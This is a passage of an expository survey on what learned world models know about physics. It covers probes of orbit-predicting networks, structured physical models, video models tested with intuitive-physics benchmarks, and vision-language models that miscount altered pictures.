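The frozen probe did not find Newton's law exactly either. Its correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force. The long-context network that Liu and colleagues classed as an ellipse model accounted for about 90%, although the two studies used different networks and data. For Venus the probe's correlation was about 0.4, and for Uranus its error was about 70%. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, the formula they ranked best was 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines. Another formula they listed was 1/(1/r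 + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance.

Both sets of results can be right, because they measure different things. The frozen probe shows that the trained network contained a good deal of information about forces. In the original experiment, the network had to learn something new and failed to build on that information. Anyone who plans to fine-tune a world model for new tasks has reason to worry about this failure, even if the model already contained the knowledge before fine-tuning.

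### Finding a force and using it

A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. An engineer could calculate the force on a car from its speedometer readings, though the speedometer doesn't use that force. Likewise, a network that fits ellipses contains enough information to calculate the force at each point, so a researcher who trains a probe on true forces may find it there.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites earlier work with language models that made this point, and notes that changing a network's internal values is a more direct test. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) describes what such a test should show. Suppose a network predicts motion by calculating an intermediate quantity I. If researchers change its internal values to represent I′ instead, its output should become what the same method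 would give for I′.

Networks have passed tests of this kind in other settings. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers altered an Othello network's internal record of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that two world models of the video games Breakout and Pong also use the game state that probes find in them. In *Physics Steering*, Fear (2025) added or removed vortices in the output of a large physics model by changing its internal values along a single direction.

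The three orbit studies rely on fine-tuning or probes instead. A more direct test would take a network in which a probe finds the force, change the network's internal values to double that force, and check whether the predicted path bends twice as sharply. If the path stayed the same, the network would be making its predictions without using the force the probe found.

Even a network that holds the right state can get the dynamics wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They started with a perfect model and added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes could read the state perfectly at every noise level, but the controller that planned with the model did worse as the noise increased.

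A simpler test is to change something that should not affect the predictions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) added a planet that exerts no force to simulated solar systems, which leaves the other planets' orbits unchanged. The squared error of a network trained to predict the next token rose from 5.5 to about 197 square AU, and to 352 when the researchers listed the planets in a different order. Predicting no motion at all would have given an error of 5.1. A network that had learned either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force would have passed this test. When the researchers ran the network separately on each pair of star and planet, adding or reordering planets no longer changed the predictions. Running it this way builds in the assumption that planets do not affect each other.

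### Supplying part of the physics

Designers can also build more of the physics into a network and leave the rest to data. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, did this for three simulated systems: charged particles exchanging energy with an electromagnetic field in a ring, a similar system on a grid, and shallow water. Their models have only about 9,000 parameters. If z lists everything about the current state, the models predict its rate of change as

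dz/dt = L∇E(z) − damping + outside forces

The model learns the energy function E from data, but the researchers supply L, which is antisymmetric. This ensures that

∇E · L∇E = 0

so the first term can never create or destroy energy, whatever function the model learns. The damping term can slow things down but not speed them up.

The researchers also specify how certain physical quantities enter the equations. If θ is the strength of gravity, for example, the model has the form

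θg(z) + h(z)

and learns g and h. After training with gravity at 1.0, the shallow-water model predicted the motion at 1.5 with a normalised squared error of 7 × 10⁻¹¹, as accurate as under the original gravity. An otherwise similar model without the θ rule had an error of about 1, and an unstructured network of the same size had an error of about 2,500.

In the ring, the team reversed the sign of the particles' charge. The structured model followed the change in all ten training runs, while the unstructured network did so in two. The particles had always circulated in the same direction during training, and the unstructured network kept predicting that direction after the charge changed. Enlarging unstructured networks to as many as 100 million parameters did not reliably fix this.

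The supplied rule provides information that the training data lack. Suppose a network is trained only on a world where the strength of gravity, θ, is 1. The data fit a force proportional to θ and a force proportional to θ² equally well, because both equal 1. At θ = 1.5 they give 1.5 and 2.25. No amount of data from the first world would distinguish the two rules, but recordings made under several strengths of gravity would. The training data in the test with bigger networks never included the reversed charge, so the test does not show that richer data would fail.

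The structured models also fail where their designers supplied no rule. When Wang and colleagues changed an exponent in the formula for the water's pressure, the error became about a billion times larger, while a version given the missing rule succeeded. They call such failures refusals, but the model gives no warning and predicts the wrong motion. The built-in damping also fails in a system that gains energy through the damping term, because the model cannot represent a negative damping rate and stops at zero. The researchers state that their method is "not unsupervised law discovery".

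### Choosing the right assumptions

Liu and colleagues used much weaker assumptions. They assumed that nearby places are alike, that small errors in the past should not ruin a prediction, and that the last two positions are enough to predict the next. None of these assumptions includes gravity or an inverse-square law, yet in a toy world with one star and one planet they were enough for a model to form a precise representation of the force. This is good evidence that a learner does not need the law itself built in. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that without such biases the correct model is "impossible to learn", but the experiments show only that particular networks failed to learn it from particular data.

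The researchers also knew Newton's theory before they started. They chose a context of two positions because Newton's equation requires two, and they knew to look for forces inside the network. Someone who did not know the theory would probably have chosen the long context because it gave the best predictions, and would have found ellipses instead of forces.

Different data could have led such a person to forces. Real planets pull on one another, so their orbits are not perfect ellipses, and deviations in Uranus's orbit led astronomers to Neptune. Both orbit experiments left out these pulls. Liu suggests training on a wider variety of motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting ellipses fails but Newton's laws still hold. Researchers could train a long-context network on systems whose planets attract each other strongly, without restricting it to the recent past. If the network then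 represented the force, and changing that representation changed the predicted orbits, the data would have had the same effect as the short context in the original experiment.

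## What models learn about physics from video

The networks in the orbit experiments received exact positions, but a world model that learns from video gets only pixels. It has to pick out the objects before it can find any law that governs them.

### Generating frames and predicting representations

A model can learn from video by learning to generate it. In the usual method, called diffusion, a separate network compresses a clip into a smaller grid of numbers. The training program adds random noise to the grid, and the model learns to remove it, using the clip's opening frames as a guide. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

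The JEPA family predicts representations instead. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, hides large blocks of a clip and predicts their representation from the parts it can see. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give a training error that amounts to

L = ‖p(f(visible)) − f̄(hidden)‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The target comes from f̄, a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow those of f. Training never adjusts f̄ directly to reduce the error, which helps prevent collapse.

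VideoMAEv2 falls between the two methods. Like V-JEPA it hides parts of a clip, but it fills in the missing pixels.

V-JEPA predicts internal representations instead of images, so people can't spot its physical errors by watching, as they can when a generated clip shows a ball passing through a table. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that researchers can measure how well V-JEPA 2 performs a task but cannot see which physical concepts it has encoded, so they need other tests to find out.

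### Balls in a simulator

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, so they knew which physical laws applied. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways as it fell. Given three frames, the models generated the rest, and a program then measured the balls' speeds from the pixels.

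For speeds and sizes within the training range, using a larger model and more videos reduced the error. With the constant-speed ball, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a model 14 times as large trained on 3 million. The measuring program itself has an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, so more data of the same kind brought no steady improvement.

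Different data did help. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls turned medium-speed balls into slow or fast ones. When some medium speeds were included in the training set, without increasing the number of videos, the model handled the remaining gaps much better. In collisions, the models also handled unseen pairs of speeds if the training data surrounded those pairs on all sides.

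Variety also mattered in a harder test, in which four of eight kinds of object fell and hit each other. There were 70 possible combinations. A model trained on six of them produced physically implausible videos for 67% of scenes with new combinations, compared with 10% for a model trained on 60. The second model also had ten times as many training videos (6 million rather than 600,000), so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

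Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. They trained one model on videos of fast balls moving right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. When shown a slow ball moving right, the second model sometimes made it reverse direction. They suggest that a mirrored video was the closest match. It cannot have been the closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But a slow ball barely moves in three frames, which may leave its direction unclear.

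To find out which features the models match on, the team trained them on combinations such as red balls and blue squares, then showed them blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the blue balls turned into squares and the red squares turned into balls. In similar comparisons, the models matched most strongly on colour, then size, velocity and shape.

This is a small instance of Goodman's problem. "Objects keep their shape" and "blue things are square" both fit all the training videos, so the model's preference for colour was an inductive bias. The bias may come partly from the training objective. A wrong colour changes every pixel of an object, while replacing a square with a circle of the same width changes only the corners, about 21% of the square's area. A model trained on ordinary video has seen blue balls and would not make this mistake, but it may make similar ones wherever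 two features nearly always occur together.

### Testing for surprise

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them pairs of scenes that are alike except that one is impossible. In one impossible scene, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Garrido, LeCun and colleagues applied this violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA. They had it predict the representation of the next few frames, and defined its surprise as the difference between that prediction and the representation of the actual frames. V-JEPA passed if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video.

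V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes that test whether a model can detect objects vanishing, changing shape or jumping from place to place. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more properties, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Guessing would give 50% on each test. VideoMAEv2 did little better than networks with random weights. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B, two language models that accept video, when asked which video was impossible. Those two language models date from 2024, so their results don't show how well today's models would do.

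For each property, the researchers gave V-JEPA whichever number of past frames produced the best score. When they used the same number for every property, its scores fell but stayed above chance.

The full training collection contained about 15 years of online tutorials, but a model trained on just 128 hours of it, roughly 1,200 tutorials, scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. However, training repeated those hours about 2,000 times to keep the total computation the same. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained on about 200,000 short clips of people handling objects, although these would total 167 hours at three seconds a clip.

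On GRASP, V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had changed colour, passed through another object or failed to move when hit. On InfLevel, it failed to detect violations of gravity and solidity. Detecting those requires remembering an earlier scene that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom collide in the training videos, or that a model may need to handle objects itself.

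"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" concludes that understanding intuitive physics does not require built-in knowledge of objects. The evidence supports this well for the three properties in IntPhys. V-JEPA still has an inductive bias from its training objective, but that objective includes nothing specific to objects or their permanence.

### Inside V-JEPA 2

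Surprise measures a model's output, but Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for physical information in the layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder. They fitted a linear probe to each layer to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. In the early layers, the probe did little better than chance. About a third of the way through the encoder, its accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output.

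The researchers repeated the search with simulated videos of a single moving ball. The ball's speed was available from the first layers, but its direction only from the same point as before, a third of the way through the layers. When they stopped certain units there from comparing nearby patches of the video, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 62%. Recognition of ordinary photographs hardly changed.

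A physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates motion, stores each object's velocity once and uses it in every calculation that needs it. V-JEPA 2 seems to work differently. It spreads direction over 40 to 50 features, and these have little in common with the features that reveal an impossible event. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a compact, reusable physical state. The second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because two of the three kinds of violation in IntPhys, vanishing and changing shape, can be recognised without knowing which way an object was moving.

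The team could also change the encoded direction to within half a degree of a target, but only by altering dozens of features together. They checked this with a probe, not with V-JEPA 2's own predictions, so nobody yet knows whether the ball's predicted path would also have changed.

### More video or a different objective

Garrido and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective matters more than the amount of video. V-JEPA succeeded with 128 hours of video, while VideoMAEv2 did badly with far more. But the two models also learned from different videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

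The surprise test may also be unfair to a model that predicts pixels, because most of its error comes from fine detail such as texture, which can hide the extra error when a ball vanishes. Joseph and colleagues found that a probe of the inner layers of the largest VideoMAEv2 model could separate possible from impossible videos, with a jump at a similar depth. Smaller versions showed no reliable jump. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also found physical information in the middle layers of a diffusion model. A network can therefore learn some physics by predicting pixels. Predicting representations appears to achieve this with smaller networks, and the knowledge then shows up in the prediction error.

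A fair experiment would train networks of the same size on the same clips, changing only what they predict, and run both tests on every network. Varying the number of clips as well would show how much video a network trained on one objective needs to match a network trained on the other.

### Scores of recent video models

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test with real footage. Its makers performed 66 experiments twice each and filmed them from three angles. A model receives the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how strongly the picture changes, and in its pixels. The maximum score is set by how closely two real recordings of the same experiment match, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its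 own video model.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the test's 198 text prompts were unclear and that 59 of its films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a stationary rubber duck, and the model Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched it, which breaks no law of physics. After corrections, six models scored between 25 and 35 out of 100 in June 2026. Grok Imagine Video was first with 34.8, and Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third.

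Even the corrected scores partly measure things other than knowledge of physics. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but only 15.7 in April 2026, with the same prompts and films. Better prompts raised the later score to 26.5, largely because they stopped the camera from moving.

The newest scores come from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, which appeared in October 2026. They tested eight models on 40 tasks, starting from AI-generated pictures instead of real footage. Their program does not compare a clip with a film. It measures quantities in the clip and checks them against a law. For example, an object thrown at speed v and angle θ reaches a height H and lands at a distance R, where

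H/R = (v² sin²θ / 2g) / (v² sin 2θ / g) = (tan θ)/4

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1/4, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. These are the overall scores of the three best models and their results on six of the tasks:

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
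| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| All 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

The gap between visual quality and physical accuracy is clearest in free fall. Every free-fall clip passed a check that the objects stay consistent and visible, yet the eight models averaged only 26.6 out of 100 overall. The check counts for 15% of the overall score, and a clip needs at least 80 out of 100 on it to pass, so the physical measurements must have averaged between about 14 and 17.

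The ice tasks show how a model can get one case right without learning the principle behind it. When plain floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice carries a 30-gram stone three times as dense as water, the stone displaces 30 cubic centimetres of water while the ice holds it up but only 10 after it sinks, so the level falls. Seedance 2.5 passed the first task and failed the second, as would a model that always kept the level constant. The scores alone do not prove that Seedance 2.5 did this, because a clip can also fail if the ice never finishes melting.

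Gao and colleagues' program gave an average score of 97.5 to simulated videos that obey the laws of physics. When judging which of two clips was more physically plausible, or whether they tied, it agreed with a human rater in 52% of cases, compared with 57% agreement between human raters.

Measurement is better evidence than another AI model's judgment. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) used automatic questions and answers to score Sora 2 at 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics. But according to Gao and colleagues, the same work found that GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of physics questions about videos correctly. If the questions were yes-or-no, and a judge with that accuracy were equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect physics, a flawless video would score about 0.65.

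Force is harder to test because nobody can measure it from ordinary footage. For *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 53 real places in 3D from photographs, dropped scanned objects into them in a simulator, and recorded the calculated forces. They asked 56 vision-language models multiple-choice questions. Most scored between 25% and 35% across the question types, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, both since replaced by newer versions, did better. Twelve of 31 models improved when the team hid the object they were asked about, so those twelve had probably been relying on general knowledge of such objects.

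Cavada and colleagues also attached small decoders to ten frozen image networks and trained them to predict the force of gravity. When they changed the strength of gravity in the simulator, the error in predicted strength more than doubled for the best networks. They take this as a sign that the networks are tied to Earth's gravity. But the decoders had trained only on scenes with a gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, so their training did not require them to learn how the strength could vary, regardless of what information the networks contained.

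### Narrow tests and familiar clips

Defenders of video models can object that these tests are too narrow. Few people film a single ball falling against a plain background, and a model may handle a busy kitchen better than a physics demonstration. Physics-IQ also has one correct answer per experiment, so a clip scores lower if the dominoes fall in a different but equally possible way.

The second point is a fair criticism of Physics-IQ, but it does not apply to tests that check a law directly. The first is less convincing for free fall, because objects fall in ordinary scenes too, and a model that had learned the law would not need a familiar background. Still, a low score in a plain scene doesn't show how large the errors are in ordinary ones, and those errors matter more to someone whose robot works in a kitchen.

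Sceptics, by contrast, worry that high scores come from training on similar clips. According to Rädsch and colleagues, developers already use Physics-IQ as a target. *Cosmos 3* reports additional scores for a procedure that generates several clips and keeps the one with the highest automatic reward, which can raise a score without the generator learning anything. The prompt can also give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling. To avoid this, Rädsch and colleagues wrote prompts that describe the set-up but not the result.

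None of this proves that a particular model has copied its answers, but the worry is reasonable because Kang and colleagues' models did almost perfectly near the training data and failed further away. Researchers could test for copying by filming new experiments in an aircraft flying a reduced-gravity arc. They would show a model one object falling slowly, then ask it to continue a film of a different object that someone has just released. A model that imitates the most similar clips would probably make the second object fall as fast as it would under normal gravity. A model that had learned how falling depends on gravity could work out the strength of gravity from the first object and apply it to the second.

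## What sight adds to a model trained on text

Video models learn from pictures from the start, so their scores don't show what sight adds to a learner that already has another source of information. Language models allow a more direct comparison, because some learned from text alone and others from text and images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a model with access to the senses and a model without it represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think the senses matter for those concepts. If the representations differ, data from people can show which is closer to human concepts.

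### How much people smell a flower

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 English words that more than 4,000 people had already rated for two published collections. Seven of the rating scales cover properties such as how pleasant a word is or how easily people can imagine what it refers to. Six cover the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five cover movements of parts of the body.

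The team gave almost the same instructions to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the team asked them how much humans experience each thing.

To judge the answers, the team measured how closely a model's ranking of the words matched one person's, and compared this with how closely two people's rankings matched. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

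| Kind of scale | Number of scales | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of imagining and similar | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For how much people experience a thing by seeing it, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For the use of feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4 generally improved most on the scales most closely related to vision in people's own ratings. How closely a scale relates to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

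Xu and colleagues conclude that training on images probably brought the models closer to people, although they acknowledge that the companies' secrecy makes the effect hard to isolate. Some of their results count against this explanation. GPT-4 matched human agreement on taste, where GPT-3.5 did very badly, yet people's ratings for taste and vision are almost unrelated. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. Images may well have helped GPT-4, but a better text model can evidently achieve much of the same improvement without them.

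Agreement with people's ratings is also an imperfect measure of error. Suppose people rate the smell of coffee, roses and bricks at 4.8, 4.2 and 0.6 out of 5, and a model rates them at 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The rank correlation is 1, even though the model rates bricks almost as high as coffee and people rate them far lower. Even identical ratings would show only that the model can reproduce what people report about their experience. An added sense could correct a model's predictions about how objects behave without changing its ratings.

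The results also depend on how researchers get answers from a model. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning a language model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings, without any new sensory input. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 newer models listed properties of abstract concepts instead of rating them, and their answers showed a large and consistent gap from people's, even though abstract concepts should depend least on the senses.

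### Colour and space from words

Text contains indirect evidence about things its readers have never seen. Writers compare orange with red more often than with blue, so a learner can work out which colours are alike. *The Grounding Gap* cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that found language models recover part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. People blind from birth also have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people.

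The same is true of space. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave a language model the names of places and used linear probes to read their approximate latitudes and longitudes from its internal activity. A model can in principle get this information from statements about distance. If town A is 3 kilometres from town B, B is 4 kilometres from town C, and A is 5 kilometres from C, the towns form a right-angled triangle.

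But the mirror image of that triangle fits the distances equally well. Adding that C lies to the right of the road from A to B helps only a reader who knows which side "right" is. The science writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem. He asked how we could explain left and right in words to aliens on a distant planet if there were no lopsided object that both we and they could observe. Physicists found an answer in 1957, when an experiment with radioactive cobalt showed that the laws of physics are not the same for left and right. The aliens could repeat that experiment to learn which side we call left.

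One labelled picture of a left hand would teach a text-trained model connected to a camera which hand is left, just as an object of known position revealed the sensitivity of Yuan and Liu's sensor. Sight can therefore remove an error that no amount of text would, and may need very little data to do so.

### A dog with five legs

Adding images to a language model does not ensure that its answers will follow them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They then asked five leading models of the time to count. On unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. These are their average results on the altered ones:

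| What the models had to count | Correct answers | Answers giving the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2% | 94% |
| Parts of logos | 6% | 93% |
| Stars or stripes on flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Rows or columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |

The average for the whole test was 17%, but that includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of which a model could get right by guessing. Without those questions, the average was 11%. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored 31% and 18% on the whole test. GPT-5's counts were correct for 85% of the chess positions but only 5% of the animals' legs. Both models have since been replaced, and Vo and colleagues give no scores for their successors.

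The grids show that these expectations do not come only from text. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no training text could have described them, yet more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

The team examined a small open model to find where information about the extra leg was lost. A linear probe of its image encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, and a probe of the last layer of its language model did so with 89% accuracy. The model's own answers were at chance, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. As with the orbit networks, a probe found information that the model did not use. The small model also counted plain rectangles with only 66% accuracy, when chance was 50%, so familiarity with animals does not explain the whole failure.

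Preferring "four" is sensible for ordinary photographs. Suppose one dog picture in a thousand shows five legs, and the visual evidence is as reliable as the encoder probe, so that it points to the right number 95% of the time. When the evidence points to five legs, the odds in favour of five are

(0.95/0.05) × (1/999) ≈ 0.019

or about one in 53. A learner that always answered "four" would be wrong about one picture in a thousand, while one that followed the visual evidence would be wrong about 50. The same prior gives the wrong answer every time in a test where every dog has five legs.

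The prior is not the only source of error, since a model can stop giving the expected answer and still miscount. To change the prior, Vo and colleagues showed two models examples of normal and altered animals and told them that the next one had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%.

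Training models to point at objects helped more. Molmo-72B can mark the position of each thing it counts, and it gave the correct count for 90% of the animals when it did so. Increasing model size without such training did not help. The 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer more often than the 7-billion version (68% against 53%) and the correct answer less often.

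Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that vision-language models still often favour linguistic cues over what a picture shows, and they trace this tendency to the language model inside these systems.

### How people do on the same pictures

These mistakes resemble those in the playing-card experiment, in which people briefly shown a red six of spades reported an ordinary card. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people the animal pictures for different lengths of time. After 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly half the time and gave the usual number a third of the time. After two seconds, 94% of their answers were right.

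People improved because they had longer to look, but a model that reasons for longer usually produces more text about the same encoded picture. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge pictures did so for only 30% of the questions and answered about half of those correctly.

The test was easier for people in one respect. Each person saw ten animals, five of them altered, so they could learn to expect alterations, whereas the models had no earlier examples in the main test.

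The models averaged 78% on the original optical illusions, which include Fodor's example of the Müller-Lyer lines, presumably because they had learned the famous answers. When the team changed the pictures to make those answers false, the average fell to 24%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 5%. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

A person can believe the Müller-Lyer lines are equal and still see them as unequal. Most of these models, however, gave the answer they had learned even when the picture contradicted it. Theory-ladenness is therefore stronger in these models than in the people in the card experiment, at least for familiar pictures.

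### Easy questions in late 2026

Today's models read pictures much better than earlier ones did, but less reliably than they read text. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must say how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of each question.

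Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved it far less than it improved work with text and symbols. One possible reason is that reasoning cannot restore a detail that the encoder has dropped. If D is the detail, E the encoded picture and R whatever the model derives from E, then

I(D; R) ≤ I(D; E)

where I is mutual information, the measure used earlier for what a recording reveals about a theory. Reasoning can make better use of E, but only another look at the picture can supply what E lacks. Vo and colleagues' probes show that this is not the whole explanation, since the extra leg was often still present in the model's last layer.

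The exam cannot show how often models misread everyday pictures. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly, and the 73% depends partly on how many visual questions they included. The exam also cannot establish that expectations caused the errors, because a model can miscount mugs without expecting a particular number.

Models still have far more trouble with harder pictures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images in November 2026, and the best, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. The models could run code and inspect the images repeatedly, but doing so more often did not always help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%, respectively).

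### What AI mathematics shows about text-trained models

Kelly and colleagues contrast such mistakes with AI's recent mathematical results. One of their examples is a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's agents that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In mathematics, the definitions and axioms specify the problem completely, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step without sensory data or experiments. A system can therefore attempt proofs, learn which ones fail, and go well beyond the arguments in its training text. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton give as their first example of learning from experience, worked this way.

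The Navier–Stokes result also shows a limit of this kind of checking. The proof establishes what follows from the equations, but not whether water behaves as they predict. Real water consists of molecules and never reaches infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it accurately before the calculated speed becomes infinite. Finding out where they fail requires measurements of real fluids.

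The broadest version of the claim that language models are a dead end is that they can only rearrange what people have already written. These discoveries refute that version, but not LeCun's narrower claim that such models cannot predict the effects of their actions in the physical world. The discoveries also do not show what text alone can achieve, because the leading models learn from images and from trial and error as well.

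The visual errors do not prove LeCun right either. The models Vo and colleagues tested had already trained on images, and more images of ordinary dogs would only have strengthened their expectation that dogs have four legs. LeCun could reply that these systems add vision to a language model instead of learning from the world first. That is an argument about architecture and training objectives. A model trained mainly on video could still learn the same expectation, since nearly every dog in its videos would have four legs.
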